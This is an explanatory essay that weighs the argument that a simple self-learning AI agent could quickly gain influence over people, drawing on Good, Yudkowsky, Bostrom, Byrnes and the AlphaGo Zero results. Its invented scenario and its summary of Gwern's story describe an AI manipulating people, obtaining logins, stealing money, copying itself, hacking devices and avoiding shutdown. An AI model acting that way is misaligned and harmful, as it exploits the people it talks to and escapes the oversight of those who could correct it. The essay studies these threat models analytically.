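# Could a simple self-learning AI agent quickly gain influence over people? The argument, and the evidence on sudden capability gains

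## The claim and its premises

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue some outcome and observes what follows. Since the 1950s, people have worried that such a machine might improve faster than its makers could handle. One version of the worry is that a simple agent, learning from its own experience, might go from unimpressive to influential over people before anyone responded. Influence here means the ability to change what people believe or do, including getting them to hand over things like money, passwords or authority.

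Suppose a programmer leaves a small program running that writes to strangers online. It isn't very good, and most people ignore it, but a few answer, and it sends more messages like the ones they answered. After some thousands of exchanges, it has a stock of openings that work on different kinds of people, and a few hundred regular readers. Some of them pay for a subscription, and the program spends the money on computing power and advertisements, so it can talk to more people and learn from them. One reader, who works in a company's IT department, likes the program and gives it a login when it asks. Nothing looks alarming on any particular day. By the time somebody proposes switching the program off, it has money in the bank, copies on several machines, and forty thousand readers who would be upset to lose it.

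### How such a program would learn

The program in the example uses reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Despite the name, a reward doesn't require the system to enjoy or want anything.

Suppose the program has two opening lines, a joke and a question, and keeps a running score V for each, starting at zero. A reply counts as a reward r of 1 and silence as 0. After each attempt the program updates the score of the line it used:

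V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

If the question gets a reply, its score rises to 0.1. A second reply raises it to 0.19, and no reply the next time lowers it to 0.171. Nine times in ten the program sends the line with the higher score. Otherwise it picks at random, so it keeps testing the other one. These rules are the whole method, which contains nothing about humour, loneliness or trust and would work the same way if the reward were a donation.

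Real problems are harder for two reasons. First, a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, as when a friendly chat in March leads to a donation in June. The usual aim is therefore to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. Second, there are too many possible messages to keep a score for each. So a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, produces the messages, and training adjusts those numbers slightly, again and again, so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable.

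Most people would start today with a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, rather than with two canned lines. Engineers split a huge amount of writing into short pieces, called tokens, and have the network assign a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its penalty is −ln p, which is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. Training adjusts the network's numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can write much like the people whose text it learned from. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, calls this imitation learning and thinks it explains both why language models became capable quickly and why they should hit a ceiling at existing human knowledge. Many researchers dispute the ceiling, partly because developers now add reinforcement learning,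 with rewards based on people's ratings or on problems whose answers a computer can check.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a loop. The model receives a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, and it writes the next action, such as sending an email or running code. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats. The loop lets the model see the results of its actions and keep working on a task for days.

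Self-learning here means that a system improves from its own experience, without people preparing each lesson. The numbers inside a language model usually stay fixed once its developer releases it, so an agent that talks to a million people may be no better at talking afterwards. It improves only if it saves notes and rereads them, or if someone retrains the model on the record of what worked. The agent could do this retraining itself, given enough access and computing power.

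### The five premises

For the example to be a realistic danger, five things have to be true.

1. A simple design is enough. "Simple" describes the method, which one can state briefly, however much the system later learns. The premise is false if influencing people takes many special-purpose parts that engineers have to design one by one.
2. The agent learns quickly alone. This is false if experience comes in too slowly, say because people take days to answer and each answer carries little information, or if progress keeps stalling until a human steps in.
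3. What it learns includes influencing people. This fails if the agent finds easier ways to collect its reward, or if it learns to get clicks and replies that leave people's beliefs and behaviour where they were.
4. Influence compounds: followers, money and access make it easier to get more of the same. It doesn't compound if the easily persuaded come first and everyone after them costs more to win, or if followers drift away as fast as new ones arrive.
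5. All this outruns any response. The premise is false if platforms, banks, rivals or the police notice and act in less time than the agent needs.

The claim requires all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it (an arbitrary figure), the claim would have about a 33 per cent chance. But an agent could still do harm if one premise were false. For example, an agent that satisfied every premise except the one about outrunning a response would still be a nuisance, and possibly expensive.

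Unlike the other premises, the response premise compares two lengths of time: how long the AI takes to gain influence and how long people take to respond. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that people can test systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board if AI improves gradually, but won't have much warning if it improves suddenly.

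### Where the parts come from

The claim has no standard statement, so the list above is reconstructed from the work of several authors, most of whom were writing more broadly about machines that surpass people at nearly everything.

The idea of speed is the oldest part of the claim. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 talk in which Alan Turing said that machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had started to think. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Six years later, his better-known version introduced the "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass any person in intellectual activities, including machine design.

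In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought its designers would need to understand the brain or human thought better. This doesn't quite deny the simple-design premise, since a vast network can still have a method that can be stated briefly, but such a machine is very different from a small program on somebody's server. The intelligence explosion argument also doesn't require the machine to influence anyone. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge quotes Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how to control it, and complains that Good didn't pursue the most disturbing consequences.

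Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, brought the starting point closer to something a small team could build. In 1998 he coined the term "seed AI" for a first system that would go on to design better versions of itself. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated, in a series of blog posts later collected as a book, whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom", and their exchange gave the idea that nickname. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky started from Good's passage and asked how fast intelligence grows when a system reinvests it in getting more intelligent. On a description that he has more or less accepted, though, even the seed starts out slightly better than a human at solving problems in general.

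In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), people become targets of the AI. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. One skill can also substitute for another, since an AI good at AI research might build its own social skills. One participant in the discussion of the chapter suggested the reverse, that an AI with extreme skill at manipulation could get human researchers to do the AI research, or that a lot of money and merely human social skill might be enough. This reader's comment is about the closest this literature comes to describing the program in the invented example.

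The fullest narrative version of the argument is a short story, Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). A researcher starts an ordinary training run, small enough to fall below a legal reporting threshold, and goes out to a bar. The run uses evolutionary search, which Gwern describes as about as stupid as an optimisation process can be while still working. Overnight the system works out that it is an agent in a world and that it could seize control of its own reward. It breaks into a badly coded website, copies itself there, steals money through a flaw in a cryptocurrency and rents computing power, using a synthetic face on video calls when a sales representative wants to talk. Then it finds a security flaw in Linux that gives it access to about a billion usable devices. It starts manipulating the public only after this. Each copy can write a reply a second, enough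 to keep more than 3,600 people busy at one reply an hour. The copies first smear the security researchers who have noticed them, then start radicalising everybody else.

In Gwern's story, influence does compound with other resources, but theft comes first and mass persuasion last. The sales calls are the exception, and they show that even modest persuasion can matter. The story is weak evidence because Gwern chose the lucky breaks, but it shows how the steps could fit together.

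Byrnes gives the most recent and most quantitative statement of the argument. His phrase "brain in a box in a basement" stands for a small team and very little computing power. He expects a future kind of AI, modelled on how the brain learns, to go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability in zero to two years, after at most about 30 person-years of further research. He guesses that training it to human level would take about one gaming graphics card. His main reason is the human brain, which he takes as proof that a fairly simple and powerful learning method exists. He also writes that "power begets power", meaning that the first AI to steal some chips would be better placed to steal more.

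This is nearly the whole list, with two reservations. Byrnes doesn't think today's language models will ever get there, so his argument doesn't support a version of the claim about a chatbot run in a loop. Persuasion is also incidental to his argument. He lists people open to "brainwashing" as one of several unexploited opportunities, along with unsecured chips and untaken profits. He says his view is a minority one, and that probably more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models.

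### Three meanings of "sudden"

Arguments about all this go wrong easily because "sudden" can mean at least three things.

A sudden capability gain can mean a discontinuity, which is a single advance that puts some measure far above its earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. If a test score has been rising by 2 points a year and one new system adds 24, the discontinuity is twelve years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that single advances worth more than about ten years of progress seem to be rare in technology.

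It can mean a rise that is fast but continuous. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes as a representative of the smooth view, expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now, and doubling in one year means growth of 100 per cent. Growth on Christiano's gradual path would be the fastest in history, but it need not include a sudden jump.

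"Quickly" can also just mean "soon." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. That shift is a change in researchers' opinions, not a jump in machine capabilities. Forecasts that extrapolate computing power give dates in the 2030s. But an arrival date doesn't show how fast capabilities will rise just before it. Vinge records that Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Good was wrong about the date, but that doesn't show whether he was wrong about the intelligence explosion.

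The claim about the influential agent doesn't require a break in the trend or a particular date. Suppose an agent starts with 50 followers and doubles them every month. After ten months it has 51,200, without any sudden jump. A platform that checked for unusual accounts once a year could miss the whole rise, while weekly checks would give it about forty chances to catch it. A sudden jump would leave less time to catch the agent, though it might also prompt people to look.

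The claim is also ambiguous about when the sudden change happens. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The "sudden emergence" hypothesis is that a long run of mostly inconsequential systems is followed by a leap to an extremely capable one. The "explosive aftermath" hypothesis is that what AI systems can do changes suddenly and dramatically once AGI already exists. Either could happen without the other, since AGI might arrive by small steps and then improve rapidly, or appear abruptly and then stall. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* notes that people who talk of a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which they mean.

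Good's argument concerns the aftermath, since it assumes a machine that is already better at design than its designers. Byrnes argues for sudden emergence and thinks self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. Gwern's story has both, a lucky overnight leap followed by a 10,000-fold gain in computing power. The small persuader fits neither hypothesis exactly, because it never has to become an AGI, only good at persuasion. It would then grow by gaining followers and money, whether or not its algorithms improved. A reader could therefore worry about it while thinking an intelligence explosion impossible, and would need separate reasons to believe in it even if an explosion were likely.

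## Whether a simple design could be enough

The main reason to think that a method that can be described briefly could learn almost anything is that human brains learn to do things like run a shop or fly a plane without being programmed for them. How far this applies to machines depends on what the brain's learning method is like, which nobody knows yet.

### The brain as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles vision, language, planning and much else. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes takes the whole cortex to be more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. On this view, the parts that handle vision and speech differ mainly in the signals they receive.

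His next step concerns the genome and doesn't require the cortex to be so uniform. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in human DNA, which has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes for the entire body. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and recording a single bit about each would take 12,500 gigabytes, nearly 17,000 times what the genome can hold. So DNA can't contain the detailed wiring of somebody who knows French or plumbing, only a way to build a brain that can learn them.

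This doesn't show that the learning method is short, since 750 megabytes could hold the text of several hundred long novels. A commenter under Byrnes's essay puts the part of the genome that codes for the brain at about 1 megabyte, and guesses that the software in a data centre running language models is more than a gigabyte. Both figures are rough estimates. If they are about right, the genetic instructions for the brain are shorter than software people already maintain, though that doesn't make them easy to understand.

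The brain's design is also general. It has barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet people have since used it to invent farming, science, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that fitting future AI to a new line of work won't require research and engineering. Many economists assume that people will have to do that work, and researchers who focus on language models often expect AI to take it over. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, and Byrnes expects a copy of the future AI to do the same. By that reasoning, the small persuader would learn persuasion the way it learned everything else, without a special module for it.

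Researchers would still have to discover this method. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations that support some of them are very simple. Byrnes guesses, based on his own views about what the brain computes, that one gaming card would be enough for the training. His estimate amounts to about a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10²². A card that does 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what the best gaming cards manage at low precision, would finish Byrnes's training in about eight months, compared with some 630 years for GPT-4's. He expects researchers would really use ten or so data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

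Other people's guesses are higher. One commenter roughly estimates that a human brain does 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, fifteen times Byrnes's number, at a cost of about $200,000 in 2025. Another thinks a single card moves data between its parts far too slowly to match the brain's dense connections, and mentions 5,000 cards, a number the commenter got from a chatbot and hadn't checked.

The cortex may not be the part that matters. Byrnes's own account of the brain, summarised in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, combines large learning algorithms with specific evolved reflexes outside the cortex. A commenter who has worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, suspects that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world, roughly as language models already do. On that view, language models lack an equivalent of the structures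 beneath the cortex, and human-level AI would be a language model with some extra parts. This could matter for persuasion, because people are born with an interest in faces and approval, whereas an agent would have only whatever interests it learned from its reward.

### Humans and chimpanzees

An older argument for a sudden gain compares humans with chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent given that life began well over three billion years ago. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout. Yet humans have developed the technology to reach the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as sticks for catching termites. If a small step in evolution brought such a large gain in success, the argument goes, a small step in AI research might do the same. AI Impacts also describes a version that treats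 brain size as the main difference between the species, which would imply that more computing power makes AI disproportionately better.

AI Impacts finds both versions weak. Evolution favoured animals that did well physically and socially in the short term, and it's unclear that humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier members of the ape family. It didn't select for skills like building rockets, and chimpanzees may be bad at engineering simply because it never helped them. Someone who had bred animals with chimp-sized brains for engineering might have got passable engineers, somewhat worse than people, and would then have seen engineering ability improve gradually. AI developers are like that breeder, since they train and select systems for the tasks they want to sell.

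People may also owe their success to groups more than to individual brains. Suppose that each generation invents one new technique and passes on a fraction k of those it inherited. The stock of techniques then settles at 1/(1 − k), which is 2 if half survive each handover, 10 if 90 per cent survive, and 100 if 99 per cent survive. So a species that is a little better at explaining things to its children could end up with ten times the technology, even if its members are no better at inventing. The numbers are made up, but they show how language could turn a small biological difference into a large practical one.

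If culture explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans, a program built on a language model doesn't have to close that gap by itself, because the model's training text gives it much of human culture at once. But language models already have this gain, so predictions of what a better learning method would do shouldn't count it again.

Byrnes has a partial answer to the cultural explanation. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, so human learning does more than absorb what a culture supplies. A language model, by contrast, would produce no grammar if its training data contained none. But a community of children invented the Nicaraguan language after schools brought them together, so the example supports the group explanation about as well as it supports his.

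The chimpanzee argument would be much stronger if individual people without their culture turned out to be radically better than apes at something evolution was plausibly selecting for. AI Impacts lists whether they are as an open question.

### A few insights or a mass of content

Suppose intelligence comes down to one simple idea. A simple technology takes only a few steps to discover, so if it is also valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. Its supporters can point out that intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and some suspect that the kinds of thinking used in a game of Go are nearly all anyone needs for a large class of intellectual work.

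If researchers haven't yet found the algorithm, the argument predicts that abilities should jump when somebody does. If they already have it in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), they mostly need more hardware, and progress would usually be smoother. AI Impacts objects that large jumps in technology are rare, even though people have invented plenty of simple things.

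Robin Hanson argued the opposite in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools, then use those tools to make even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. If a few key insights could quickly put a small group far ahead of everyone else, this group should have managed it. But its tools didn't make it radically productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

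Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which come from a large community of builders and users. He titled a later chapter "I Heart Cyc", after a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. Human brains did take over the world, and he attributed the difference largely to how quickly each improvement becomes an input to the next. He accepted Hanson's list of conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, including "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Engelbart's failure is decent evidence that having the right vision early isn't enough, but he was making tools for people to think with, and a machine that learns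 by itself might not need the same community around it.

A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* makes another argument for Hanson's side, based on evolution. Evolution works through small changes that are each useful on their own, so the brain's method should consist of many separate innovations (the commenter uses twenty as an example). An AI with only some of them might be extremely expensive to run, or only about as capable as an unskilled person, and researchers could spend years finding the rest.

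Another commenter replied with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. The analogy holds up well if researchers copy the brain, but less well if they develop their own method, since they would presumably keep whatever worked along the way.

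### What language models show

Language models offer a partial test of this dispute, and the result partly supports both sides. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of the method behind them. Still, current systems took many years of research, and they need an enormous amount of text. Content mattered a great deal, as Hanson expected, but engineers didn't have to type it in fact by fact. With a simple training rule, the models could learn it from documents that people had written for other reasons.

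Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimated how much of the progress came from better learning algorithms. Developers made a huge gain in 2017 and 2018 by switching from an older kind of network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He estimates that all later improvements to the core algorithm together raised training efficiency by less than a factor of ten, or about 30 per cent a year. One technique, which uses only part of the network for each token, contributed a factor of two or three. Five other well-known changes together contributed less than a factor of 1.5, and he allows another factor of two for things he may have missed. Multiplying the highest of these figures gives 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9.

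Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving by a factor of about four a year. Over seven years, that would compound to a factor of about 16,000. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, such as those from the work it takes to keep new chips busy.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model from the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, roughly 600 times as much as nanochat's $73. Byrnes suggests that better data might account for a factor of 8, more than the factor of 5 he gives to better learning algorithms. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to tuning the software to the hardware. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit and didn't check them in detail.

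He cares about the split because it suggests whether other people will have time to watch a future method get better. They will if an efficient version takes thousands of person-years of small improvements, but not if researchers get close to the best version quickly. He thinks the history of language models modestly supports the quick view. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argues that any long tail of improvements in language models comes from their reliance on data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

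This is thin support for a sudden takeoff. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and that the analogy isn't strong evidence either way. His factor of ten also leaves out reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and tool use, because they don't translate neatly into savings of computing power. These changes turned text predictors into agents. His claim that the next method won't depend on training data is also about a method nobody has seen.

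A simple persuasive agent may not need to learn language from scratch. Nobody can train a good language model at home, but anyone with a decent computer can download one and run it in a loop. The programmer's contribution would still fit on a few pages, and somebody else would have paid for the training data and computing. The premise that a simple design could be enough is therefore fairly safe for an agent that only has to talk as well as existing models do, but much less safe for a program that has to start from nothing and end up far beyond human ability.

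### Why nobody has found a better method

If a far better learning method exists, it's odd that nobody has found it, since finding it would be so profitable. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they became possible. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, the reshaped "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved despite a $1 million prize, and the work of Judea Pearl, whose simple framework for reasoning about causes came after decades of confusion.

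Some of these examples fit AI better than others. The wheeled suitcase is a weak comparison, because luggage makers weren't spending billions of dollars on the problem of heavy suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, so nobody knows whether the proof is simple. Pearl's work is a closer match, because many able people had thought about causes and missed an idea that looked elegant afterwards. Physicists had to understand the nucleus before they could achieve nuclear chain reactions, and Byrnes thinks AI may need a similar advance in understanding. Simple discoveries do sometimes come late, but the examples give no reason to expect one in any particular decade.

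Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that there is much left to find. One pointed out that several rivals to the Transformer match its performance without substantially exceeding it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck could be a limit of the whole approach, which would leave room for a method as different as the one Byrnes has in mind.

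In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander writes that a new method could arrive soon, but he doesn't expect it to cause a sudden jump in capability. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted T years a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t. The Transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent in about five years. The rule is crude, and its estimates depend on which past advances one picks.

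Alexander also expects AI companies to try existing proposals for new methods once language models stop improving, and he thinks progress will most likely resume from the same level and at the same rate. Byrnes instead expects a sudden jump that starts with researchers whose toy models hardly anyone takes seriously.

### Whether a weak version would come first

Greenblatt's main objection, in his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, is that whenever the new method arrives, somebody will have a worse version before anyone has the complete one. The worse version might need a thousand times the computing of a human lifetime to match top experts, so it would first become useful in a large data centre. Developers would also combine it with language models to get results sooner. He expects someone to use a large cluster to train a system that automates big chunks of AI research, which would be hard to overlook,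 more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) on a gaming card.

He draws some evidence from board games. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. Even for AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, he estimates that reaching strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing as reaching skilled human play.

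Byrnes answers that something has to cause the delay. People who expect smooth progress can argue that developers will already have exploited any easy source of improvement, such as more chips or more copies, but they can't argue this about every ingredient. Smooth progress would require a bottleneck that is slow to remove but still allows the AI to do impressive things in the meantime, and Byrnes can't see what it would be. If researchers get stuck on a detail, he thinks they will be able to look it up in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written about the brain.

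Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck is efficiency. Closing a thousandfold efficiency gap with the brain takes research, and he thinks it unlikely that having the outline of a design would be enough to make everything work.

They also disagree about imitation. Byrnes thinks that adding it to a brain-like learning method would make the method worse. For example, when Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks him what he means, and she would learn less if part of her brain made her repeat his words. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another's examples, and that developers would find some way to use the data even if the brain doesn't.

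Byrnes then compared language models to the older Go programs, and his new method to AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that if the comparison holds, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and then be overtaken by a system that used vast computing resources over a year or two. Greenblatt seems to be right, and that scenario is very different from one in which a powerful AI is built in a basement.

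One commenter on the essay sees about a 3 per cent chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, will build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has powerful AI. The commenter sees a higher chance, perhaps 10 per cent, that before AI can fully automate AI research there will be a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress.

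The same commenter counts the massive investment in AI as about two-to-one evidence for slower progress, because people who expected gradual progress predicted it, while the basement view implied almost nothing about it. Evidence of that strength would lower 90 per cent confidence in the basement view to 82 per cent, and 50 per cent confidence to 33 per cent. The 3 per cent estimate is for a far harder feat than the small persuader's. An agent could become very good at persuading people even if it fell well short of superintelligence and took much longer than two weeks.

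## How quickly an agent can learn from its own experience

The best evidence that an agent can learn quickly by itself comes from board games. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that began by playing Go at random, without having seen any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles.

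### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player about to move will win. Both outputs are useless at first because the network's adjustable numbers start out random. The program then repeats a loop.

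1. Before each move, it looks ahead. It explores 1,600 lines of play, favouring moves that have led to good positions so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. It counts how often the search chose each move and turns the counts into new probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's first guesses, because the search has checked what happens next. The program picks its move using π.
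3. It plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p gets closer to π and v gets closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which makes the search stronger too.

The training penalty for each position is (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that discourages extreme values inside the network. If the network had estimated v = 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the first part would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Raising the estimate to 0.6 would cut it to 0.16. The second part is a large reason the method learns so much from each game, because the search provides a target for every move, while the result is only one piece of information about the whole game.

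AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly 19 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee for months, starting with human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. It then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

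Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It always predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught program, and it played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day. Human beginners learn "ladders", a capturing sequence, early, but the self-taught program learned them only late in training.

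A few weeks later, DeepMind generalised the method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The new program, AlphaZero, used almost identical settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a separate copy trained for each game. It passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading shogi program, Elmo, in under two. In a hundred-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, calls it the first program to be both general and strong. The result supports the premise about speed. It also supports the premise that a simple design could be enough, since Stockfish relied on decades of hand-crafted chess knowledge.

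### A jump or a steep trend

People who disagree about sudden AI progress have drawn opposite lessons from Go. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes AlphaGo as a real discontinuity from earlier Go programs, whereas chess programs improved gradually. Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75 per cent chance of winning, allow a rough estimate of the size of AlphaGo's jump.

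In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano, who was arguing for gradual progress, estimated that DeepMind's best Go system was about ten years ahead of the previous trend. He thought Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and he put DeepMind's system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put the system 11 years ahead. He lowered this to about ten years, twice his first guess, after allowing for extra hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings. AI Impacts calls jumps of around this size rare.

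His explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in computer Go before DeepMind, so a well-funded team could make a lot of easy progress. AI Impacts raises a similar question about AlphaZero's ability to play several games with one method, which might also count as a jump. If few people had been trying to do that, the jump is weaker evidence about fields where many people are trying. AI Impacts hadn't investigated how many had been. Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of retrospective analysis because someone looking back can usually find a measure on which past progress looks smooth.

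AlphaGo's progress probably looked fairly smooth inside DeepMind, though the public saw only a few matches. Silver and colleagues give Elo ratings of 3,144 for the version of October 2015, 3,739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. That is a gain of about 1,000 points a year for two years, five times the earlier rate that Christiano gives. AlphaGo Zero also improved smoothly during its three-day training run.

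Christiano's explanation makes a similar jump in persuasion less likely. Advertisers, political campaigns and fraudsters have worked on changing people's behaviour for a long time, so there should be fewer easy gains left than there were in Go. They may still have missed something, particularly methods that require a separate conversation with each person.

### What made it fast

AlphaZero had an exact simulator and a clear score, and it could play many games quickly. DeepMind gave it the rules, which it used to work out the position after any move, whether the game was over and who had won. The simulator helped during play as well as training, because it let the program look ahead. Without looking ahead, the network inside the strongest AlphaGo Zero had a rating of only 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program.

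AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate them. One such chip would have needed about five years. AlphaZero's ability to beat Stockfish after four hours therefore depended on a large company's computers, and a program on a home computer would learn far more slowly by the same method.

The small persuader in the invented example has none of these advantages when it writes to a stranger. It can't calculate what she will answer, so it can't look ahead as reliably as a Go program can. A reply doesn't show that she has changed her mind. If the first approach annoys her, the program can't undo that and try another. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped to extend such techniques to other "structured problems" such as protein folding, energy use and new materials, all of which have measurable results.

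### How language-model agents learn

The simplest way for a language-model agent to learn is to keep notes. In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn and colleagues had an agent attempt a task, find out whether it had succeeded, write a few sentences about what went wrong and reread them before trying again. In a text-based simulation of household chores, it eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. But it was retrying the same tasks, so some of the gain came from remembering the answers to those tasks. In a simulated online shop the notes didn't help, and the researchers stopped after four attempts. Notes are quick and anyone can add them to an agent, but they don't make the model that reads them more skilled.

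In a second method, the model sets its own exercises. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), these are based on short computer programs. The model writes a program and an input, and ordinary software runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of the three (the program, the output, or an input that would produce that output) given the other two. The software checks each answer, so no person has to write or mark the exercises.

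The model also gets a reward for proposing useful exercises. If it solves an exercise in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − s, except that an exercise it never solves gets 0. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.125 for seven, and 0 for none or all eight. This trains the model to propose exercises it can only just solve, which get harder as it improves.

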